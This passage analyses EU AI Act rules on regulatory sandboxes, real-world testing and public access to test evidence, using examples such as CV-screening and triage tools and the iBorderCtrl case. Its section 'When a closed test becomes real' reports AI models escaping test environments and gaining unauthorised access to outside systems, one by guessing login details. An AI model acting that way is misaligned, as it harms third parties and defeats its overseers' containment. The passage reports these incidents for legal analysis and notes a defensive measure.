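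The wording also has a smaller gap, because the paragraph makes both "providers and prospective providers" liable for damage, but the sentence on fines mentions only prospective providers. A company that enters a sandbox to modify a product already on sale is a provider in the ordinary sense. The legislature probably did not intend to exclude such companies, since the article gives no reason to treat them worse.

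Participants can still face claims for damages. If the CV tool wrongly rejects a real applicant during a test, that person can sue under national law, even if the provider fully followed the plan. The authorities also keep their corrective powers, so they can order changes to a system even when they cannot fine its provider.

### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) commented on the draft on 6 March 2026. It objected to "economic viability" as a selection criterion because authorities may be unable to judge it and the AI Act does not mention it. It also wanted closer cooperation with the authorities that protect fundamental rights, since a sandbox authority can stop a project over risks to those rights.

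The recitals of the final text suggest that the Commission accepted both points. They also reflect the 2026 amendment and tighten the common procedure:

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final recitals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common templates | Authorities take them into account | Authorities apply them and depart from them only where strictly necessary |
| Assessing the proposal | Maturity and economic viability | Maturity only |
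| Fundamental rights authorities | No specific role | Involved where the project falls in their field |
| Fees for larger companies | Proportionate to costs | Equal to actual costs |
| Public bodies | No special rule on fees | Same terms as SMEs, so normally free |
| Appeals | Available under national procedures | Applicants also have a right to be heard, to see their file and to receive reasons |
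| AI Office sandbox | Not covered | Covered |

Two other EDPS suggestions do not appear in the final recitals. One was to create sandboxes for particular technologies as well as particular sectors. The EDPS argued that language models invent facts or show bias for reasons that have little to do with the sector, so an authority that sees only hiring tools might notice these problems but miss their cause. The recitals mention only sectors, although they do not rule out sandboxes for particular technologies.

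The EDPS also asked for a clear reminder that every sandbox project needs a valid legal basis in data protection law. Article 59 provides one for certain public-interest projects, and other participants have to find their own. The omission of this reminder does not change the law, but a small company could easily assume that permission to enter a sandbox includes permission to use its customers' data.

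### Reusing personal data in the public interest

Data protection law generally allows organisations to use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for, or a compatible one. The European Commission's *Article 59* page describes an exception for sandboxes. A participant, which can be a private company, can reuse lawfully collected data to develop, train and test a system that serves a substantial public interest in one of five areas: public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration and services.

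Article 59 would apply to the melanoma software discussed earlier. In a sandbox, the developer could train the software on photographs of moles that a hospital took to treat its patients. The developer would first have to show that it needs these photographs to meet one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and that anonymised or artificial images would not be enough. Unlike the exception for detecting bias, which also applies outside sandboxes, Article 59 covers training the system as a whole.

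The developer must keep the photographs in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can access. It must also watch for high risks to the patients and be able to stop the processing. It may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside, and it must delete the personal data when it leaves the sandbox or the retention period ends. The technical file includes a full description of the training and testing, along with the results, and the authority publishes a short summary of the project. According to the European Commission's *Recital 140*, all other duties and rights under data protection law still apply.

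One condition, that the processing must not lead to "measures or decisions affecting the data subjects", could cause difficulty in medicine. It stops a developer from experimenting on the treatment of people who never agreed to it. Read literally, it would also prevent a hospital from calling back a patient if the software found, in an old photograph, a melanoma that a doctor had judged harmless. No authority is likely to insist on this reading, but the developer, the hospital and the data protection authority should settle in the sandbox plan what they will do in such a case.

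A private employer's hiring tool falls outside the five areas, so its provider needs another legal basis to train on old applications. A public employment service could argue that its tool for matching jobseekers with vacancies improves a public service. For police work, the reuse must rest on a specific EU or national law as well as Article 59.

### The optional sandbox at the AI Office

The 2026 amendment also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises. The law firm CMS reported at the proposal stage that the sandbox would operate from 2028, but the final article contains no date.

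The amendment gives SMEs and small mid-caps priority access, but few of them will be able to use it. The companies that the AI Office supervises are rarely small, because they usually belong to a group that trains its own general-purpose model, or run a platform or search engine with at least 45 million users in the EU.

If the AI Office opens no sandbox, these companies may have none to join. According to the amendment's recitals, the scope of the EU sandbox should avoid overlap with national ones, and Article 57 preserves the right of member states to run sandboxes for systems "under their supervision". That wording seems to exclude a hiring tool supervised by the AI Office from national sandboxes. But according to the recitals to the Commission's implementing rules, any provider within the scope of the AI Act should be able to apply. A national authority that admitted such a tool would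 be advising on a system it has no power to police.

### What earlier sandboxes have done

Spain created its AI sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, before the AI Act was final, and based the requirements on the Council's version of the draft law. The decree limited the scheme to 36 months. The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and in December of that year the Spanish authority, AESIA, used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act, as Marcelin reports. The 16 guides cover subjects such as risk management, human oversight and technical documentation, and companies that never entered the sandbox can read them. The guides are good evidence that the authority learned something from the sandbox, but not that the 12 systems became fairer or safer, or reached the market sooner, than they would have without it.

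Norway's sandbox has a longer record, but it deals with data protection law. The country's data protection authority received 25 applications for the first round of its AI sandbox and chose four projects in early 2021. Projects usually last three to six months and end with a report. The national welfare agency, NAV, was one of the first participants. It wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave so that its advisers could call fewer unnecessary meetings. The sandbox team concluded that NAV probably had a legal basis for using such a tool to support decisions, but that its right to train the model on past cases was much less certain. This is perhaps the most useful kind of result a sandbox can produce, because NAV discovered the problem before putting the tool into service, and testing could not have solved it. The remedy was clearer legislation.

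France's data protection authority has run sandboxes on a different theme each year. The first, on digital health in 2021, attracted more than 60 applications. The authority supported 12 projects, four of them intensively. In 2023 the theme was AI in public services. One participant, the Paris transport operator RATP, wanted to detect incidents using sensors that measure distances instead of recording ordinary video.

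Elsewhere the work is still preparatory. The Bundesnetzagentur describes a German pilot that simulated a sandbox, and the EU is funding the EUSAiR project to help national authorities set up sandboxes.

### The British evidence on funding

The best statistical evidence comes from the FCA's sandbox for financial technology. In the first two rounds, the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of those tested their products. It later reported that at least 40% of the firms that completed tests in the first round had received investment during or after them. On its own, this figure is weak evidence that the sandbox helped firms attract investment, because the FCA had picked firms with innovative products and a plan for testing them, and investors look for similar qualities.

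Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) tried to deal with this problem in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*. The FCA admitted firms in successive rounds, so the researchers could compare firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. All of them eventually passed the same selection, so they are more alike than participants and outsiders are. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

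This design removes much of the selection problem but not all of it. Firms choose when to apply, and a firm may well apply just as its product becomes ready for customers, which is also when it would look for investors. Some of the increase could therefore have happened without the sandbox.

The result should also be applied to the AI Act with care, because it concerns firms' funding and survival. A hiring tool can attract investment while treating applicants unfairly. Cornelli and colleagues found signs that the sandbox helped partly by reducing investors' uncertainty about the firms. If investors treat a place in an AI sandbox as a mark of quality, they will be assuming an approval that it does not confer under the Commission's rules.

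### Capture, uneven supervision and scarce places

An authority that has spent six months helping a company with its product may find it hard to take action against that product later. Critics call this regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to share the interests of the companies it regulates. Article 57 adds to the pressure by requiring authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation". Authorities also have to report on their sandboxes every year, so they will want successful projects to show.

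Sandbox authorities face less financial pressure to be lenient than notified bodies do. SMEs normally pay nothing and larger companies pay only the costs, so an authority does not lose income by being strict. Involving data protection authorities and other regulators also helps, because they have no particular reason to defend the project. The draft rules also required the sandbox authority to give market surveillance authorities additional information about a system on request. That makes it harder to hide a problem, but it gives participants a reason not to disclose their tool's weaknesses, which a sandbox is supposed to reveal. The protection from fines should make them more open, although it would reassure them more if it clearly continued after release. A country could reduce the risk of capture by having different officials run the sandbox and investigate complaints, which the Act permits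 but does not require.

Marcelin warns that national authorities will have unequal resources and that providers might choose the least demanding sandbox. Neither Article 57 nor the draft rules tied a provider to its home country. Article 58 also requires every member state to recognise participation in any national sandbox and give it the same legal effects. A provider of a CV tool for the German market could therefore choose a sandbox in another country whose authority has no statisticians, and German officials would still have to take the resulting exit report positively into account.

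The Commission's main answer is common selection criteria and templates, and the final text makes the templates harder to ignore. These will make exit reports look alike, but they cannot make a small authority as good at finding bias as a large one. Exit reports are not binding, which is a better protection. The German authority has to consider the report, but it can still test the tool and reach a different conclusion. A report that gives figures would hold up under such testing, unlike one that merely praises the provider's efforts, so a provider has some reason to choose a competent authority, but only if it expects scrutiny.

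The shortage of places is probably the most serious limitation. Article 58 requires sandboxes to "keep up with demand", but Norway's first round admitted 16% of applicants, France's first at most 20% and Britain's first two 34%. If all 27 member states matched Spain's 12 systems, the EU would have room for 324 at a time. Guidance can share the lessons with everyone, as it did in Spain, and this works for questions with a general answer, such as how to organise a technical file. It works less well for the questions that the Act leaves most open, because a pass rate that suits one hiring tool may be wrong for another.

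The places may also go to the wrong companies, since a provider that invites an authority to examine its unfinished product is probably fairly careful already, and careless providers have no duty to apply. An evaluation that compared participants with other providers would therefore make sandboxes look more effective than they are. Authorities with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lot and follow both those admitted and those turned away. The recitals of the final rules provide for an evaluation, possibly by an independent body, but do not mention any such method.

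Sandboxes also take up authorities' staff time, and the same Marcelin note cites a World Bank warning that paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. In a country that has barely managed to appoint a market surveillance authority, an engineer who spends half a year on one start-up's CV tool cannot use that time to inspect tools already on sale.

### The December 2026 recommendation

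In early December 2026, the member states agreed a recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. It sets out the minimum elements of a shared European framework and asks governments to keep the administrative burden low for companies and authorities (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The Commission had proposed it on 9 September together with its European Innovation Act. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) notes that the proposal is not binding and looks like modest coordination, but sees it as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

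The recommendation changes little for the sandboxes under the AI Act, which already have binding, more detailed rules. It matters more for the sandboxes that countries run under other laws, because it leaves room for authorities to temporarily exempt participants from certain legal requirements. Article 57 gives authorities no such power. They can use their discretion within the law and spare a participant a fine, but they cannot waive the AI Act's requirements for a system that is going on the market.

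Some companies will need both kinds of sandbox. A company developing AI to balance a local electricity grid might need an exemption from the energy regulator to try out new tariffs, and advice from the AI authority on accuracy and human oversight. Article 57(4) requires the authorities in charge of the two sandboxes to cooperate but does not provide for a joint application, so the company may still have to apply twice and agree on two plans.

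## Real-world testing outside a sandbox

A provider that cannot get a place in a sandbox, or does not want an authority's advice, can test an unfinished system on real people under Article 60 of the AI Act. The provider organises the test itself, and a market surveillance authority approves the plan. In some countries, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond.

### Where the laboratory ends

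Article 2(8) exempts laboratory tests from the Act, but not real-world tests. According to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* page, real-world tests are meant to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

A provider that runs a real-world test without meeting the conditions in Article 60 may have put an unassessed system into service, and could be fined for that. A fine would be harsh for one lost consent form, but reasonable if the provider never submitted a testing plan.

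Providers need real-world tests because a laboratory cannot reproduce how people use a system at work. For example, when a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects applicants, the harm depends on whether recruiters review the rejections. A trial with busy recruiters can show how often they do.

The boundary between laboratory and real-world testing is not always clear. Running the tool on last year's CVs on the provider's own computers is laboratory work, and letting recruiters fill vacancies with its rankings is a real-world test. It is harder to classify a test in which a supermarket chain feeds live applications into the tool but hides the rankings from its recruiters, because the tool processes real applications without affecting anyone's chances. A cautious provider would follow Article 60 in that case. Companies and other stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on the Act's research exemptions,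 according to Interoperable Europe.

Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Until then, a provider can lawfully release such a tool without a conformity assessment, so it has little reason to follow the Article 60 procedure to test it.

### The conditions in Article 60

Suppose the provider of the CV tool wants the supermarket chain to use it for four months. The provider first writes a real-world testing plan covering the objectives, method, places and people involved, duration and monitoring. The Commission must specify the plan's contents in more detail. The provider submits the plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place.

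If the authority does not answer within 30 days, both the test and the plan count as approved under the Act. But where national law does not recognise approval by silence, the provider has to wait for a decision.

The provider must also register the test in the EU database, where tests for police and migration authorities go into a non-public section. A provider from outside the EU needs a legal representative in the EU. Data may leave the EU only with the safeguards that EU law requires. The provider and the supermarket chain sign an agreement on who does what, and the provider gives the chain the instructions for use.

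The test may last only as long as necessary, and six months at most. The provider can extend it by another six months without a second approval, but must notify the authority in advance and explain why the extension is needed.

During the test, qualified people at both companies must oversee the tool and have the authority to intervene. They must be able to reverse and disregard its output, so the chain could not send automatic rejections and fill the jobs the same day. The provider must also protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, but this condition does not mention other vulnerabilities, such as long-term unemployment.

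If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and reduce the risk immediately. If it cannot reduce the risk, it must suspend or end the test. It also needs a procedure for recalling the system quickly. The provider remains liable for any damage under the ordinary rules. When the test ends, it informs the authority of the final outcomes.

The Act's bans still apply during real-world tests. For example, an employer could not test emotion recognition on its cashiers, except for medical or safety purposes.

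### Informed consent

Under Article 61, the provider must obtain people's freely given consent before testing the system on them. It must explain the purpose of the test, any inconvenience, the expected duration, and how to have the system's output reversed or disregarded. It must also give them the test's registration number and a contact. The provider must date and document the consent and give each participant a copy.

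Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage, and can ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. The provider needs their consent to the test and, separately, a legal basis under data protection law for using their data.

Providers can test without consent only in law enforcement, and only if asking for consent would make the test impossible. An example might be software that assesses whether a suspect is likely to reoffend, since suspects who knew about the test might behave differently. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people tested, and the provider must delete their data afterwards. The safest design is to hide the results from the officers handling the case, because an officer who has seen a high risk score would find it hard to disregard. People who do not know about a test cannot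 withdraw from it or complain, so their protection depends heavily on the authority's supervision.

### How authorities supervise a test

Authorities can demand information and make unannounced inspections, on site or remotely. Under Article 76, they can order changes to a test, suspend it or end it if they learn of a serious incident or have other grounds to believe that the conditions in Articles 60 and 61 are not met. They must give reasons and explain how the provider can challenge the decision.

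These powers are wide, but an authority cannot use them to stop a test merely because it is a bad idea. It can refuse approval if it reads the plan on day 20, but if it first reads the plan on day 40, after its silence has counted as approval, it has to point to an incident or a breach. For tests inside a sandbox, Article 76 lets the authority relax the time limit and even the condition on vulnerable people.

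### The 2026 extension to regulated products

The 2026 amendment opened Article 60 to Section A products, such as medical devices and toys. Before then, a manufacturer of melanoma software could follow all the rules for medical trials and still have no clear basis in the AI Act for testing the software on patients outside a sandbox.

The amendment added Article 60a for Section B products, which include vehicles, aircraft and now machinery. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission expected wider real-world testing to benefit the car industry in particular. Each country decides whether to allow such tests. If it does, it must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The manufacturer of a saw that learns to recognise hands therefore needs its government to allow the tests, while a toy maker can use Article 60 directly.

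The frameworks must include most of the conditions in Article 60, but they differ in three ways:

| Condition | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Authority approves it, possibly by silence | Manufacturer and authority must agree it |
| Registration in the EU database | Required | Not required |
| Output that people can reverse and disregard | Required | Not required |

The last difference is understandable, because once a car's AI system has braked, nobody can undo it. A country's framework must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, so the country can compensate by requiring a safety driver.

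Consent is harder to apply on a public road. Article 60a keeps the requirement, and the Act defines a test subject as someone who "participates" in the test. A passenger clearly participates, but the legislature is very unlikely to have meant to include pedestrians, because the manufacturer would then need a signed form from everyone who crossed the street. Pedestrians therefore depend on the framework and traffic law for protection.

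In their recitals, the European Parliament and Council explain that these tests should show whether products meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Those requirements will apply to Section B manufacturers later, through sectoral law, so manufacturers can use the tests to collect evidence in advance. The tests must comply with existing product law, but that law may not prevent Article 60a from applying "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". This wording could cause disputes about which vehicle rules a test car may ignore.

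### A hospital tries out a triage tool

Suppose a company has developed software that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department by urgency, based on their symptoms, pulse and blood pressure. Annex III lists such triage tools, and this one is also a medical device. The company has tested it on old records and now wants a hospital to try it for six months.

The hospital and the company need an approved plan, a registered test, a written agreement and trained nurses who can overrule the tool. The condition that output must be reversible is difficult to meet, because a nurse who corrects a wrong ranking can't undo the 40 minutes that a patient with a heart attack has already waited. The hospital could reduce this risk by having nurses rank every patient first and allowing the tool only to raise a patient's priority.

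Even then, moving one patient up the queue moves others down, including some who refused to take part. The hospital could provide an extra doctor for patients whom the tool moves up. It could also begin by hiding the tool's rankings from the nurses and later comparing those rankings with the patients' diagnoses.

Medical device law adds further rules, because the trial is also a clinical investigation. An ethics committee must review it, and a doctor or another qualified person must be responsible for the patients' care. If a wrong ranking could lead to death, the software is probably in the highest risk class, and the trial needs express authorisation under the Medical Devices Regulation. The company then could not start just because the AI authority had not replied within 30 days. If a patient died because of a wrong ranking, the company would report the death mainly under medical device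 law, since the AI Act requires incident reports for medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights.

Consent also affects what the trial can prove. Suppose 20,000 patients arrive in six months and 200 of them need immediate treatment. Of these, 150 are unconscious or too confused to consent, and 40 of the other 50 agree. If the tool misses a share m of such patients, the chance that it misses none of n patients is:

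(1 − m)ⁿ

With 40 patients, this chance is still about 5% when m is 7%, so a perfect result would not rule out that the tool misses one urgent patient in 14. With all 200 patients, a perfect result would rule out miss rates above about 1.5%. The 40 may also differ from the 150, since unconscious patients cannot describe their symptoms. The company can use old records to fill part of this gap.

Suppose a patient agrees to take part and withdraws an hour later. A nurse must assess the patient again without the tool, and the patient must not lose their place in the queue for withdrawing. The withdrawal does not affect what has already been done. The hospital keeps its ordinary medical record because it needs the record for treatment and national law normally requires it.

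The AI Act lets a patient who withdraws from the test request deletion of their data. The Medical Devices Regulation, however, allows the company to keep using data collected before the withdrawal, subject to data protection law, and requires it to keep the trial's documentation for at least ten years. The company should agree with the ethics committee beforehand which data it will delete, and tell patients before they consent. Deletion can distort the results. If the tool ranks 30 patients too low and ten of them withdraw in anger and request deletion, those ten errors could disappear from the data. An anonymous count of withdrawals and errors would preserve the evidence without keeping anyone's personal data.

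### How the safeguards compare with those for clinical investigations

A hiring tool has only the AI Act's safeguards for real-world tests, besides general laws such as those on data protection and discrimination. The triage tool also has those for clinical investigations:

| Safeguard | AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Medical Devices Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Only if another law requires it | Required |
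| Authority's permission | Approval, possibly by silence after 30 days | Express authorisation for the riskiest devices; many others can start once the application is valid, unless national law differs |
| People who cannot consent | No special rule | Allowed under strict conditions, including in emergencies |
| Compensation for injury | Ordinary liability law | Insurance or a similar arrangement |
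| Results | Final outcomes go to the authority | Full report, normally within a year, with a plain summary |

The emergency rule in medical device law lets doctors include an unconscious patient in a study and ask for consent later, if the patient can expect a direct benefit and the added risk is minimal. Article 61 of the AI Act requires consent beforehand and has no emergency exception. Article 60 leaves other EU law on testing products unaffected, so a company could argue that the emergency rule still applies. Relying on that argument would be risky until a court or the Commission confirms it.

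### Approval by silence

Silent approval allows a test on real people to begin even if no official has read the plan. This is most likely where authorities are short of staff, and later inspections are also least likely there. For a hiring tool, there may be no ethics committee either, so possibly nobody outside the two companies will have examined the test.

The argument for treating an authority's silence as approval is that an overloaded authority could otherwise block a useful test for months, and the provider might then release its system with less evidence. The provider must still meet all the other conditions, and the authority can still inspect the test. Medical device law also lets some trials start without express authorisation, although an ethics committee has to review them first.

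Approval by silence after 30 days seems acceptable for a trial in which recruiters make their own decisions before they see the tool's ranking. It is much harder to defend when an error could injure someone or make them lose their job. The legislature evidently saw no need for it in Article 60a, which requires an agreed plan. Countries can also avoid the problem, because approval by silence depends on national law. If a country has no market surveillance authority, the provider has nobody to send the plan to, so the 30 days cannot begin.

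### Consent when one side has more power

A job applicant may agree to a test because refusing could look uncooperative. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board considered it unlikely that employees could freely refuse their employer's request to use their data. It has raised a similar concern about clinical trials whose participants are ill or depend on the institution running the trial. A patient in pain who wants to see a doctor faces similar pressure to agree.

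Article 61 addresses this by requiring that consent be freely given and that people who withdraw suffer no disadvantage. But a rejected applicant cannot easily prove that refusing consent was the reason. The design of the test can protect applicants better than the wording of the consent form. The provider could collect the consents itself and never tell the supermarket who refused. Recruiters would handle all applications as usual while the tool ranked the participants in the background. This would test the ranking but not how recruiters respond to it. To test their response, the provider could pay experienced recruiters to assess past applications with the tool, so that no real job depends on the result.

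Dropping the consent requirement because consent is imperfect would leave applicants worse off, since they might never learn about the test. But their consent should not be a reason to accept an unsafe or unfair test.

### When a closed test becomes real

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that their models had reached real systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google then disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details that it treated as part of the test.

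Article 60 almost certainly did not apply to these tests. They examined the hacking abilities of general-purpose models, not high-risk systems used for their intended purpose, and the companies were not trying to verify compliance with Articles 8 to 15. Whether other parts of the Act apply is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Constantin cites lawyers who think the research exemption exempts testing from the Act. That argument is weaker for any model already on the market, because Article 2(8) covers only activity before release. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could begin in December, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

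The same accident could happen with a high-risk system. Suppose a provider tests a recruitment agent with what it thinks is a dummy email account, but the account is real and the agent rejects 300 actual applicants, without a plan, approval or consent. Read literally, the definition of real-world testing may not cover this, because the provider did not intend to gather data outside a simulation. If so, the provider's carelessness would exempt it from the conditions that apply to deliberate real-world testing.

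A better reading is that Article 60 applies at the latest when the provider learns that the test is running in real-world conditions. The provider would then have to stop the test, since it could not meet the article's conditions retroactively. Data protection and liability law apply in any case. The provider should also tell the 300 applicants that their rejections were a mistake. Providers could prevent most such accidents by blocking outgoing connections and checking the block before each test, without relying on the agent to recognise real accounts.

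## What outsiders can learn about tests and assessments

People who take part in a real-world test must receive its registration number, but they normally cannot use it to look up the test. Under Article 71(4), only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can read the entry unless the provider agrees to make it public. Most other evidence from tests and assessments is just as hard for outsiders to get.

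### Who can see what

Access to information about tests and assessments depends on whether a person works for an authority, uses the system professionally, is affected by its output, or is just interested, like a journalist or researcher. The table is based on Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act.

| Evidence | Authorities | Deployers | Affected people | Public and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
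| Technical file | Full access where relevant and necessary | No general right | No | No |
| Test results | Full reports, and test data if needed | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use | Accuracy figures, if the instructions are public | Accuracy figures, if the instructions are public |
| Notified body's certificate | Yes | Copy in the EU database for biometric systems, except in policing and migration | Same as deployers | Same as deployers |
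| Sandbox exit report | The authority that writes it; the Commission only if the provider agrees | Only if provider and authority publish it | Only if provider and authority publish it | Only if provider and authority publish it |
| Registration of a real-world test | Market surveillance authorities and the Commission | Details from the provider, if they take part | The number, if they take part | Only if the provider consents |
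| Other entries in the EU database | Public part; few can open the police and migration section | Public part | Public part | Public part |

Authorities see the most, but under Article 78 they may request only data that are strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets, and must delete the data once they no longer need them. If a researcher asks in 2031 for the test data from a 2028 investigation, the authority may no longer have them. Article 78 still allows authorities to issue warnings, and it preserves the exceptions in EU trade secrets law, which cover, for example, journalism and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

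The AI Office's published decisions on breaches must include the company's name, the decision's main content and any penalty. The Act places no similar duty on national authorities, which will supervise most hiring tools.

Equality bodies now have to request documents through the market surveillance authority. But a recital by the European Parliament and Council confirms that they keep any power other laws give them to question a company directly, so how much they depend on the market surveillance authority will vary by country.

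Deployers receive the instructions for use, which must cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce it, risks from foreseeable misuse, planned changes and human oversight measures. An employer that wants the full test report has to negotiate for it. A supermarket chain with thousands of vacancies could make the report a condition of purchase, but a small shop probably could not.

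### The EU database

The Commission runs the EU database, which must be easy to search and machine-readable. For a CV-screening tool, the public entry gives the provider's contact details, the tool's name, purpose and status, and the countries where it is available. It also includes the declaration of conformity, the instructions for use, and a short description of the data the tool uses and how it works.

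The instructions are the most useful part for outsiders because they state the tool's accuracy. In the earlier example, the tool passed 81.7% of qualified applicants overall, but 85% in group A and 75% in group B. The overall figure would appear in the instructions and therefore in the database, but the group figures might not, so an outsider could see a reasonable average without learning about the gap.

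For biometric systems such as stadium cameras, the entry also includes a scanned copy of the notified body's certificate. The certificate must state the conclusions of the assessment, and it and its annexes must together contain all information relevant to evaluating conformity. But the database rules do not mention the annexes, so a provider might leave them out.

Public authorities that use a listed system must register that use and include summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments. Private employers do not have to register their use, but Article 26 requires them to tell applicants that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The article does not expressly require employers to name the product, and an applicant needs the name to find the right entry.

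Several kinds of system are missing from the public database:

- Providers of AI for critical infrastructure register it at national level.
- AI in regulated products does not have to be in the database unless its use is also listed in Annex III, as with software that ranks emergency patients.
- Systems in the grace period have no entry while it lasts.
- Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section.

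Only the Commission and the authorities that supervise such systems can open the non-public section. Unlike the public entries, its entries omit the description of how the system works, the certificate, the declaration of conformity, the instructions and the summaries of impact assessments. Limiting what a hacker could find explains these omissions better than secrecy from the public, who cannot read the section anyway.

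The public does not even learn how many face-recognition or lie-detection systems exist. Articles 49 and 71 do not require publishing these numbers, although doing so would hardly help criminals.

The database will probably contain little before 2 December 2027. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define the high-risk class. It did not postpone Article 49, which requires registration, but providers presumably have nothing to register until the law classifies their systems as high-risk.

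### The dispute over exempt systems

The 2024 law also required providers to register any listed system they considered not to be high-risk. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping this duty to save costs, since providers would still have to document their reasoning and show it to authorities on request. In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that this would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good grounds.

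The European Parliament and Council kept the duty to register, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they cut two of the entry's nine items, the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The entry still includes the provider, the system's name, purpose and status, and the Article 6(3) condition the provider relies on.

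Deleting the reasons makes the exemption harder to challenge. If a program extracts years of experience from CVs, the public may learn that the provider calls this a "narrow procedural task", but not why it thinks misreading a CV poses no significant risk. An outsider who doubts the provider's assessment can complain to an authority, which can demand the full reasoning.

Deleting the list of countries was probably a mistake. It saves the provider very little work, and an Irish authority can no longer search for the exempt tools on sale in Ireland. The legislature also seems to have overlooked a cross-reference, since Article 49(4) still requires entries for police and migration systems to include the deleted item.

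Even the short entries could reveal patterns. A researcher could count how often providers use each condition, or notice that one company has registered its whole range of recruitment software as "preparatory". An authority could use such a pattern to decide where to look first, though it would not prove a breach.

### Explanations for affected people

Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer might answer that the tool ranked the applicant 212th out of 300, mainly because the applicant lacked shop experience, and that recruiters read only the first 50 CVs. The applicant would understand the rejection better but would still not know whether the tool treats similar people unfairly. Article 86 gives the applicant no access to test results and places no duty on the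 provider.

The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where no other EU law already provides one. Data protection law provides one for significant decisions made solely by automated means, and the Court of Justice of the EU clarified its scope on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the check worked, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets.

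The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

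The judgment stops companies from refusing any explanation simply by claiming a trade secret, but it does not give outsiders access to the technical file. It entitles a person only to an explanation of a particular decision, and the authority or court may still withhold the sensitive parts. It also covers only automated decisions, and many employers will say that their recruiters make the decisions. That defence is weaker since the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, in which the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A CV score that recruiters almost always follow might also qualify.

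People who suffer physical harm will have another way to get information. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products released after 9 December 2026, including software. If a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. A patient whose melanoma the software missed could obtain test reports this way. The directive does not cover discrimination, so a rejected job applicant could not use it.

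### The iBorderCtrl case

The best-known lawsuit over access to AI test documents concerned iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million in EU funding. Its researchers developed a virtual border guard that questioned travellers through a webcam and checked their faces for signs of lying. They planned trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

In November 2018, Patrick Breyer, a German politician who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for documents on the project's authorisation, ethics, legality and results. The agency released some of them and withheld others to protect the project partners' commercial interests, so Breyer sued.

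On 15 December 2021, the General Court ruled partly in his favour. The court found that the agency had failed to decide on his request for the authorisation documents and had to release passages on the ethics and law of such technology in general. The agency could withhold passages about the particular technology in iBorderCtrl, including its ethical risks and the project's results.

The General Court accepted that the public had an interest in debating whether such technology was desirable and whether public money should pay for it. But it considered that the project partners' duty to publicise their results, including through scientific articles, sufficiently protected this interest. Breyer argued on appeal that the public needed the documents earlier, while it could still influence the research. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal on 7 September 2023.

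Outsiders could learn something about the system's accuracy from scientific articles. In 2018 the developers reported an accuracy of about 75% in a test with some 30 volunteers. If 100 of 10,000 travellers lied, a system with that accuracy would flag 75 liars and 2,475 honest people, so 97% of its alarms would be false. Anyone could calculate this without seeing a confidential document. But the developers had chosen what to publish, and nobody outside the project could check whether the reports on the trials matched the articles.

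The case offers little guidance on commercial high-risk systems. It concerned unfinished research, and the judges applied the EU's general law on access to documents, which covers only documents held by EU bodies. That law would apply to files at the AI Office. Access to files at a national authority depends on national law and on Article 78. The provider of a CV tool keeps its own technical file, so there may be no public body to request it from.

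A system like iBorderCtrl would now be high-risk if a provider released it, because Annex III lists "polygraphs or similar tools" for border control. The provider would register it in the non-public section.

### What makers of medical AI publish

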